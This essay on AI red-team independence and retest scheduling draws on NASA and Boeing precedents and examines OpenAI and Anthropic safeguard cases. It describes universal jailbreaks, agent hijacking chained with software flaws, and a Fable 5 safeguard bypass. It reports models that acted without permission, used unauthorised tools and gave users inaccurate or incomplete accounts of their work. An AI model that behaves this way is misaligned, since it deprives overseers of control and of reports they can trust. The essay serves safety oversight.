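The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in 2003 that managers had left engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the managers should have had to show that it was safe. Safety staff attended important meetings but did little to challenge the analysis, and they depended on the shuttle programme for resources. The board called for an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and have the sole power to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it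 directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA set up an independently funded engineering and safety centre in 2003. It then gave its chief engineer authority over technical requirements, and he delegated that authority to named engineers. In 2006 it moved to a broader system. Programme managers handle cost and schedule, while separate engineering, safety and medical authorities can take a disagreement up their own reporting line. A manager may go ahead at her own risk while the dispute is open, but she must tell the next level up. When the risk is to people's safety, those people must also consent.

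The new system soon faced a dispute over a shuttle launch in July 2006. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against flying because they were still worried about foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle landed safely. Both objectors kept their jobs, and the chief engineer later became the agency's acting administrator. Everyone could see who had objected and who had accepted the risk. But both objectors were among NASA's most senior officials, so the episode is weaker evidence about whether a junior engineer would have felt safe doing the same.

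The safety record is too short to show whether the reform worked. The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without losing a crew. But NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 68% chance of 22 safe flights even if nothing had improved.

### Boeing's employees and the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of certifying aircraft to employees of the companies that make them. At Boeing, these employees act on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing pays and manages them. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House Transportation Committee included the figures in its 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people.

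The survey measured perceptions, so it can't show how many approvals changed or that pressure caused the crashes. But it found something a count of complaints would have missed, because employees who fear the consequences of complaining are the least likely to complain. An AI company could ask its red team the same two questions if someone outside the company collected the answers. A team of six is too small for anonymity, so several companies might have to pool their results.

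In December 2020, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA a say in who does this work, protected employees' direct contact with the agency and set penalties for managers who interfere. Boeing also reorganised the unit. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law found fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation than before. But managers who might want an employee's approval could still retaliate, especially through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom Boeing furloughs first.

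### Where the comparison with AI fails

A Boeing employee who refuses an approval is backed by the FAA, because Boeing can't deliver an airliner that the FAA won't certify. The tester who rejects the stage-play filter has only the authority that her employer chose to give her and can take back.

NASA's technical authorities also had many written requirements to defend. The filter's only requirement may be its pass condition, which the engineers probably helped write. NASA could spend weeks on a dispute because it launched only a few shuttles a year, whereas a company may change a filter three times in a week. Astronauts can also consent to the risk they face, unlike people who live near an amateur bomb-maker.

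An AI company that copies NASA's organisation chart gets less independence from it than NASA did. Officials at NASA's headquarters had political reasons to want launches, but they had no financial stake in them. At an AI company, moving the red team closer to the chief executive may move it closer to the people who would gain most from a release. Reporting to independent directors is better, although they may own shares too.

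### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and a spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

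According to Constantin, neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two accounts differ on whether what remains counts as a team. Constantin warned in the original article that no single team could now see the whole picture, but by OpenAI's account, Jain can.

It is also unclear how much changed in July. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that in April 2025 a spokesperson already described the work as distributed across several teams. This followed news that an earlier head of Preparedness had left the role some weeks before. Aleksander Madry, who held the role before him, had moved to a job on AI reasoning in July 2024. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reports that OpenAI told CNBC he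 would still work on AI safety. A team that changes leaders twice in a year may find it hard to build the standing it needs to refuse something, though none of this shows that OpenAI was punishing anyone.

There is a good argument for placing safety specialists inside development teams. A biologist who works with the people training a model can object to a dataset before they use it, while a separate team might find the problem months later and have to settle for a filter. She also hears about small changes that nobody would think to report to another department. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2024, when it disbanded its Superalignment team and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research.

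That argument is stronger for building safeguards than for judging them. Specialists who helped choose a fix aren't independent of it, and if they are scattered across teams, each may miss a weakness that shows up only when someone compares cases. A company could embed its specialists and still have a small separate group for retests. The public accounts don't show whether OpenAI has such a group for these areas, who decides the leads' pay, or whether any of them can reject a fix.

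### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the case. All three had been pressing OpenAI to keep its models' written reasoning readable so people could monitor it.

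Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, describes what led up to the firings. On 1 September, a news site published details of a technique in OpenAI's Astra model, and the company began looking for the leaker. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher METR had hired to help read the Hugging Face logs. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

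OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described and denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns. It later said that it hadn't approved Signal, but that using the app wasn't the only reason for the firings. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI adds that all three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

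The researchers believe OpenAI used these reasons as a pretext, and say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He points out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups. He had shared a proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt, but says he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets.

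Wang's case has less to do with METR. She says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. By her account, she had needed access to the inbox for earlier work, had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year before, and reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem but didn't say publicly what was.

Several important facts are still missing:

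- OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled, or whether any of it reached METR.
- Nobody outside the company has shown that their safety advocacy played a part in the decision.
- It isn't clear whether OpenAI would have fired other employees for the same conduct.
- Nothing in the public accounts suggests that any of the three had just rejected a safety fix.

The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who used disappearing messages at work. Its account would look much stronger if it had fired people with no history of dissent for this, while the researchers' account would look much stronger if the company had usually given those people a warning.

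Older cases give some context but can't settle this one. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, he says the company told him it fired him instead of warning him because of a memo he wrote about security. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* describes the firing of Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI says she discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. These cases make the suspicion of retaliation more reasonable, but outsiders tend to hear about disputed dismissals and not about critics who kept their jobs.

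On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may affect how other employees behave. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but fear would be a fairly predictable reaction to seeing METR's main contact walked out of the building. It would also weaken outside testing. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on.

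Outside testers who complain publicly about an AI company risk losing their access to it, but an employee who did the same could lose her job. In December, Alex Meinke of Apollo Research said publicly that OpenAI wasn't giving his team the access it had promised. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that Meinke had misrepresented the offer and called it disappointing that he was trying to influence decisions while talks continued. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

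### Protecting the person who rejects the fix

Companies have good reasons to enforce secrecy. In October 2026, US agents arrested a former OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A red-teamer may know working attacks that would be dangerous if they got out. If she gives one to a stranger, the company should be able to fire her, even if she has rejected many bad filters.

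Someone who rejects a fix needs to know the rules for working with outside safety groups beforehand. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired asked the company to spell out those rules. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi calls the quality of the rules a key early test, because OpenAI would have expressed support for open discussion whether or not it meant it. Useful rules would name the approved messaging app, set how long people must keep messages, list what they must remove from documents, and name someone who will answer questions within a day. Clear rules would also help the company defend a justified dismissal.

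Other protections could cover any employee who has signed a rejection or worked with an outside evaluator in the past year. Before a manager could fire her, cut her pay or move her, a board committee would review the evidence and check how the company had treated others for the same conduct. She would get the reasons in writing, even if the company kept them from the public. The committee should also look for smaller penalties, such as leaving her out of meetings, because a manager who can't fire her could still make her job miserable. For ordinary findings, the whole red team could sign the verdict so the engineers don't have one person to blame.

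The law offers partial protection. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act protects employees who handle the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must meet a high standard of proof that it would have punished her anyway. The act doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients. Its definition of catastrophic danger is also narrow. A chatbot explaining ordinary explosives probably wouldn't qualify, so the tester who rejected the stage-play filter would have to rely mainly on her company's own rules.

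## Release dates and the time left for a retest

The tester who rejected the stage-play filter could still pass a weak fix if the release date left her too little time to retest it, even if she had a veto, a boss with no stake in the launch and a board committee protecting her job.

Her pass condition requires two testers and 80 hours of work in total, which takes five working days if they split it evenly. Suppose she rejects the filter 12 working days before the new chatbot is due for release, and the engineers need three days to build another fix. Each round of fixing and retesting takes eight days, so there is time for only one full round. If the second fix fails too, the engineers can have a third ready on day 11, leaving the testers one day to test it.

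Nobody needs to overrule her at that point. She tests for a day and truthfully reports that she found nothing, and somebody else then writes "passed" in the release notes.

### Twelve working days

She could agree to three-day retests instead. Each round would then take six days, so two would fit before the release date. Suppose each fix independently has a 50% chance of failing. The chance of reaching the release date without an accepted fix is then 50% with one long retest and 25% (0.5 × 0.5) with two short ones, so anyone who cares about the date will prefer short retests.

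Building the fix faster has the same effect:

| Days to build a fix | Days to retest it | Full rounds in 12 days | Chance of no accepted fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 25% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 12.5% |

A team that writes a filter rule in one day gets three attempts before the release date, while a team that spends a week on retraining gets one. Even if each attempt at the rule has a 60% chance of failing, the first team has only a 22% chance of missing the date. The deadline therefore gives engineers a reason to build a narrow fix, even if they want a broad one.

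The table treats short and long retests as equally hard to pass, which makes the short ones look better than they are. Suppose instead that half of all fixes are narrow patches, that testers never fail a good fix, and that they find bypasses at a steady rate that would catch 90% of narrow patches in a five-day, 80-hour retest. They would catch about 75% in three days and 37% in one. The release notes would list a fix as "passed" after any of these retests, but the chance that it was a narrow patch would be about 9% after five days, 20% after three, and 39% after one.

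Shorter retests give the engineers time for a second try. Under these assumptions, two three-day rounds therefore end with a good fix about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for one five-day round. But the two short rounds also end with an accepted narrow patch 17% of the time, compared with 5% for the five-day round. That may be a good trade if the chatbot swears too much, but it probably isn't if the chatbot gives bomb instructions, especially if the company could move the release date.

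### Reports of compressed testing

The best-known complaints about testing time concern OpenAI. In July 2024, the Sun Journal carried a Washington Post report about the launch of GPT-4o that May. Three people familiar with the matter said that safety team members had felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks because OpenAI's leaders had already chosen the launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

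The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that the tests lasted one week and quotes an anonymous source: "We basically failed at the process." A member of OpenAI's preparedness team described the timing as "squeezed", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. In Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, an OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners.

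In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says that the newspaper spoke to eight people and that the tests had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. When a reporter asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated *Preparedness Framework*.

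These reports are about the first round of tests, so they contain little direct information about retests, but they suggest how a team can run out of time for one. If the first round takes up the whole week before a launch, a serious finding on Friday leaves no time to check a fix.

Automated attacks also make it hard to compare testing times. OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. With 10,000 such chips, that search would take about three days. A short test in 2026 could therefore involve far more attempts than a long one in 2023, although more chips would not help a chemist read the answers faster.

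### How much time testers had in 2026

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, four private red-teaming organisations got access on 3 June. OpenAI says it revised the safeguards in response to their findings during that period and mitigated every finding before launch. The testers saved time because they had worked with OpenAI on earlier models and could see the reasoning of the program that monitored conversations and whether a classifier had flagged each attempt. A real attacker would have to work much of that out by trial and error.

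Five weeks is enough for several rounds of fixing and retesting. But OpenAI doesn't say in its account of this work how long the testers had with each revised version, or whether the people who found a jailbreak also judged the fix.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tested GPT-5.6, and a shortage of time doesn't seem to have been the problem in this case. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks it had heard about, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. So OpenAI had good reason to think some of its fixes were narrow when it released the model.

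OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of steps, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each step will struggle. That is reasonable for jailbreaks that work only once, but less reassuring here because some of the institute's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as developing an exploit. OpenAI also bans accounts and limits the most sensitive abilities to approved users, which might still stop an attacker who gets past the filters. More days of retesting would not have settled whether those measures were enough.

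### OpenAI cancels a release

Release dates sometimes move. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the company's safety team had found that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

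This would have been hard to fix in a few days. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks but its behaviour had got worse in other ways, and OpenAI still had to investigate why. A crude fix that made the model stop and ask more often could easily have made it give up more often too.

The problem also appeared soon after a very good test result. *GPT-6 Astra*, published when OpenAI launched the previous model in September, describes a new test based on the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, had done so 48% of the time. GPT-6.1 Astra may have passed the same test, but within weeks OpenAI had found other ways it exceeded its instructions. Skipping a retest because the last version passed is therefore a considerable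 risk.

It isn't publicly known who cancelled the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This explanation doesn't establish whether Jain made the decision, recommended it or agreed with it afterwards. If the decision went through the *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive had final authority over it, but it may have gone through another process.

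The cancellation is good evidence that internal tests can stop an important launch at OpenAI. It also fits the company's promise, after the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, to treat bad behaviour as a possible reason to block a release. But it is much weaker evidence that the red team has any authority. Nothing public suggests that a senior executive wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra and that testers prevented it, and only such a disagreement would show whether testers can block a release.

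Waiting may also have been easier than usual because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and politicians and journalists were watching the company closely after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI didn't hold back the whole generation either, as Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, came out in October. OpenAI said it was more likely than the previous Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about what it couldn't do.

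### The replacement

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after announcing that it had cancelled the model's predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before OpenAI's rival Anthropic was due to go public. OpenAI therefore had a reason to avoid another delay, though this doesn't show that it hurried.

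Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the September problem OpenAI solved. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's own summary, which says the new model had similar results to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Misleading reports were one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, so a comparison with that model would have been useful. OpenAI also changed how the new model handles high-risk requests, after finding that it had become easier to jailbreak.

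SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit and outside tester, published its schedule in unusual detail in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It tested whether the model would help people evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio got access to the model |
| 30 October | It reported that, with the separate biology filters off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests |
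| 6 November | OpenAI supplied an updated version |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivered its final report; the updated version had refused every request |
| 17 November | OpenAI released the model |

The people who made the finding also retested the updated version, which is more than many findings get, but the schedule had room for only one retest. If it had failed, another week of building and another of testing would have ended on 27 November, ten days after the release. OpenAI might have moved the date again, or it might have decided it didn't need to, because versions with the full production safeguards had refused every request throughout.

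The jump from 2.1% to 100% also comes from a single set of requests, so OpenAI may have fixed the whole class or mainly requests like SecureBio's.

Other outside results can arrive too late to help the public judge a launch. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out on 1 December, two weeks after release. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, so its results don't show whether any fix worked.

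### Reserving days and freezing the system

A company can reserve retest days before the first test begins, when nobody knows what the findings will be. It should plan for the first fix to fail. With eight-day rounds, 24 working days would allow three attempts and reduce the chance of having no accepted fix to 12.5%. But that is nearly five weeks, and half the time the first fix would pass and 16 of those days would be unnecessary.

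Teams are tempted to use the days reserved for retesting on other work. If the engineers start ten days late, the plan may still show 24 days for retesting when only 14 remain, which is enough for one round. A manager can also keep postponing the first test until the system is "stable", so the reserved period never starts. To prevent this, someone who isn't responsible for the launch should control the reserved days, and the release should be delayed by a day for each one that other work uses up.

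The testers also need the system to stay the same while they attack it. Without a freeze, repeated small changes can postpone a verdict indefinitely, because each one gives somebody a reason to restart the retest. The engineers may not intend this and may just keep noticing things they could improve. A freeze delays other improvements, including some that users would like, and the company needs an exception for urgent security repairs.

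A freeze is also worthless if the company tests one version and releases another. Even a company that uses outside testers can have trouble at this step. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, had a fix that the outside testers hadn't verified. If the engineers insist on a change during the freeze, the finding should stay open and the release should wait until the new version passes, unless the company can ship without the affected function.

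### Releasing part of the system

A company can keep its release date and still spend five days on the retest if it ships without the risky function. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the company released the model for defensive work such as reviewing code but blocked it from creating exploits, and that trusted customers would get more advanced uses later. The stage-play company could launch its chatbot on time with scriptwriting switched off.

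Turning off scriptwriting would hurt playwrights, and the testers would still have to check that the switch works. Some problems also can't be confined to one function. GPT-6.1 Astra's habit of exceeding its instructions could presumably have appeared in almost any long task, so OpenAI had no obvious single function to turn off.

After the launch, nobody is in a hurry any more, and the testers may move to the next product. This does little harm while scriptwriting is off. But a product manager might bring it back for 1% of users as an experiment, then for 5%, and eventually for everyone, without a retest. The company can prevent this by giving control of the switch to whoever records the verdict.

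Restricting who can use the system is a similar compromise. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 in a limited preview and kept testing it during that period. With GPT-6.2 Astra, it planned to let only a small, separately approved group use a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. The restriction hurts honest users who can't get approval, perhaps because they work for a small firm or live in an excluded country.

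The restricted stage has to last long enough for the retest. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, but planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". A stage that short may help engineers find crashes and overloaded servers, but it would be too short for an eight-day round of fixing and retesting.

A trial with approved users that turns up no failures also proves very little. Suppose a failure occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, and 1,000 approved users have five conversations each. There is about a 61% chance that none of them will see it. Approved users are also less likely than the public to be trying to build a bomb. If the company treats the lack of reported failures as a pass and doubles the group every week, it will eventually reach a full public release with the retest still overdue.

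### Accepting a fix until a set date

The company can also accept the fix for a month, as in the override for the radio-script failure, while users bear the remaining risk. The month has room for only two eight-day rounds. If each fix has a 50% chance of failing, the acceptance will expire without a working fix about one time in four. The company should expect to switch scriptwriting off fairly often and tell its customers so in advance. Otherwise, an extension will look like the only practical choice when the date arrives.

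A company can avoid the retest by renewing the acceptance every month or, less visibly, by changing the version number. If it accepts a weak filter in version 4 until June and releases version 5 in May, someone can argue that the old deadline no longer applies. The deadline should stay with the finding even if the product's version or name changes, and the company should book the testers for specific days before anyone signs the acceptance.

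The board could also ask how many days have passed since the tester reported each open finding. There may be a sensible explanation each time a freeze restarts, a trial grows or an acceptance is renewed, but this count shows the total delay. If "fiction gets bomb instructions out of the model" has been open for 200 days and nobody has done a five-day retest, the directors can ask why without understanding the filter.

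## Three fixes followed from finding to acceptance

The stage-play filter is an invented case, so every detail of its retest is available. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less about their real fixes, but three cases have left enough of a record to ask what failed, what the company changed, who retested it, what the pass condition was, and who accepted the result. The three cases are OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and a classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after a US government order had led the company to withdraw the model.

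### Repeated rounds on OpenAI's biological safeguards

In May 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute began attacking the safeguards that OpenAI uses against biological misuse. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI describes it as an ongoing collaboration, separate from any single launch. That should have made it easier to report a bad result, since no particular release date depended on it.

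The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, and they had far more help than an outsider would. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. They could read the written reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations, so when a monitor blocked an attempt, they could often see why. OpenAI also switched off some protections so they could attack one part at a time.

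In each round, the institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on particular results. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting its policy enforcement, and to others by training its classifiers further.

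When the testers tried the product from end to end, they also found settings that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation, a problem that had little to do with clever prompts. The stage-play company would have the same problem if its filter read every typed message but never opened attached files, and retraining the filter would not fix it.

OpenAI also improved its monitoring using a set of universal jailbreaks that the institute had found, and measured the improvement against the same set. That test alone is close to a replay of the original attacks. But the institute kept designing new attacks using inside knowledge of the safeguards, and a narrow patch was much less likely to survive those than to survive a single retest.

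According to OpenAI, the institute thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, and it argues that a real attacker would probably be banned before finishing.

How reassuring this is depends on how easily people can open new accounts. Suppose developing an attack sets off 200 flags and OpenAI closes an account after 10. The attacker then needs 20 accounts, which might stop a lone amateur but probably not an organised group. An attacker could also do some of the early work on a model that nobody monitors. OpenAI doesn't claim that universal attacks had become impossible, so someone at the company must have accepted the remaining risk. Its description of the fix doesn't name that person or group.

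It doesn't give a pass condition either, so outsiders can't tell how difficult an attack had to be before OpenAI considered the safeguards good enough. Before-and-after times like those in Davies's talk would have made "substantially" clearer. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing across three campaigns, but hours measure the testers' effort, not how often they succeeded. It would also help to know how many of the dozen or so fixes the institute rechecked individually, and how many ordinary biology questions the stronger safeguards blocked.

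The public knows the institute's verdict through OpenAI's summary. The institute could presumably have objected if OpenAI had badly misdescribed its view, so the summary is decent evidence that the safeguards improved, but weaker evidence about how much risk remained.

### A one-day fix for ChatGPT Agent

That same July, OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix a security problem that another government body had found in ChatGPT Agent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, had studied the product during an early-access period and then attacked the released version.

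The team found two new conventional software vulnerabilities. At first it thought attackers couldn't exploit them, because other parts of the design prevented it. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker's instructions take over an AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

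A quick fix can still be a broad one. Once engineers know where a conventional software flaw is, they can often repair it completely, and repairing any essential link stops the whole chain. But the hijacking looks like one of the weaknesses that, as Sinha and colleagues argue, nobody yet knows how to close. If OpenAI repaired the software flaws but left the hijacking largely unfixed, someone could build a similar chain from the next software flaw. In its account, OpenAI doesn't specify which links it changed.

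The account also includes no retest by CAISI or anyone else. OpenAI's engineers probably replayed the attack before they closed the finding, but because it had only worked about half the time, one or two failed attempts would have been very weak evidence that the fix worked.

OpenAI published both stories in the same post as examples of successful collaboration. The biological work gives a much better reason to trust its fixes, because the people who broke the safeguards kept attacking the repaired versions for about three months.

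### GPT-5.5 and an unfinished retest

By April 2026, the AI Security Institute was testing safeguards against a different danger, cyber misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak elicited forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks where the model uses tools.

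The institute's other results suggest why this mattered. One simulation involves a 32-step takeover of a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in 1 of 10 attempts according to the system card, or 2 of 10 according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-run company would have been a harder target, but the institute thought the result might mean the model could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once it had a way in.

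OpenAI combined refusal training, account enforcement and restricted access with a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model judged the responses and blocked the risky ones. After the jailbreak, OpenAI made several updates to its safeguards, but the system card doesn't identify them.

The institute then tried to verify whether the final safeguards worked, but couldn't because the version OpenAI had provided contained a configuration problem. OpenAI discloses this in the system card, and The Decoder gives the same account, based on the institute's own report.

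OpenAI does say that the final version blocked all the verified, high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns. But the system card describes those campaigns under a separate heading from the institute's work, so the claim doesn't clearly cover the six-hour jailbreak. If the final version had blocked that one too, OpenAI could have said so in one more sentence.

Even for the attacks it covers, the claim is about jailbreaks that testers had already found. The campaigns replayed old prompts and also confirmed that later configurations held up better against strategies the testers had used before. A skilled tester needed six hours to beat the first version with a new attack, but the card gives no such figure for the final version.

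OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which had an internal version of the safeguards report, found that the cyber safeguards sufficiently minimised the risks. The published card doesn't record whether the group knew that the institute's retest was incomplete, or whether it considered waiting. The release went ahead without a pass or fail verdict from the institute.

An executive could reasonably have made that decision and accepted the risk, even knowing all about the missing retest. Anyone using the jailbreak would also have had to avoid the account checks, other outside testers had attacked the safeguards, and OpenAI's own tests had found that the model fell short of its "Critical" level for cyber capability.

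Finishing the retest looks quick by comparison, however. The institute already had a working technique, and OpenAI had the list of requests. Sending that list to a correctly configured version might have taken an afternoon, and a fresh six-hour attack would have taken roughly another day. Perhaps the institute's testers weren't available, or the problem was discovered too late. Otherwise, learning whether the updates had worked would have justified a delay of two or three days.

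The institute later found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which makes it less likely that OpenAI had blocked the wider class of attacks in April. But GPT-5.6 was a different model with different safeguards, so the GPT-5.5 fix could still have stopped the attack it was meant to stop.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. A good enough bypass of Fable 5's safeguards could, in principle, give anyone the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

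The US government, the AI Security Institute, private firms and internal teams had already attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But the institute thought it was getting closer to one. In a release-day post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Davies reported "substantial progress". His team had needed a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps with tools.

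The finding that led the government to restrict the two models seems to have come from Amazon. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. In its letter, the department threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a copy that Bloomberg News saw and News Times (2026) described. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

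Amazon's view of the finding isn't public. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an Amazon spokesperson says governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details of those discussions. Anyone trying to judge how serious the bypass was has to rely on Anthropic, which wanted its model back, and on officials, who had to justify the order.

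### Whether the finding was minor

Anthropic's main argument was that other models could do the same thing. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. It also says that Anthropic gave the single exploit demonstration to eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and all of them reproduced it. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing that a less capable model wouldn't have provided without a bypass.

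Anthropic also argued that the bypass had reached only the outer edge of what the safeguards block. It sets its classifiers to stop many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them reaches something harmless instead of something dangerous. Anthropic calls this band of requests a "safety margin", and had made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It considered Amazon's technique to be routine defensive work inside that margin.

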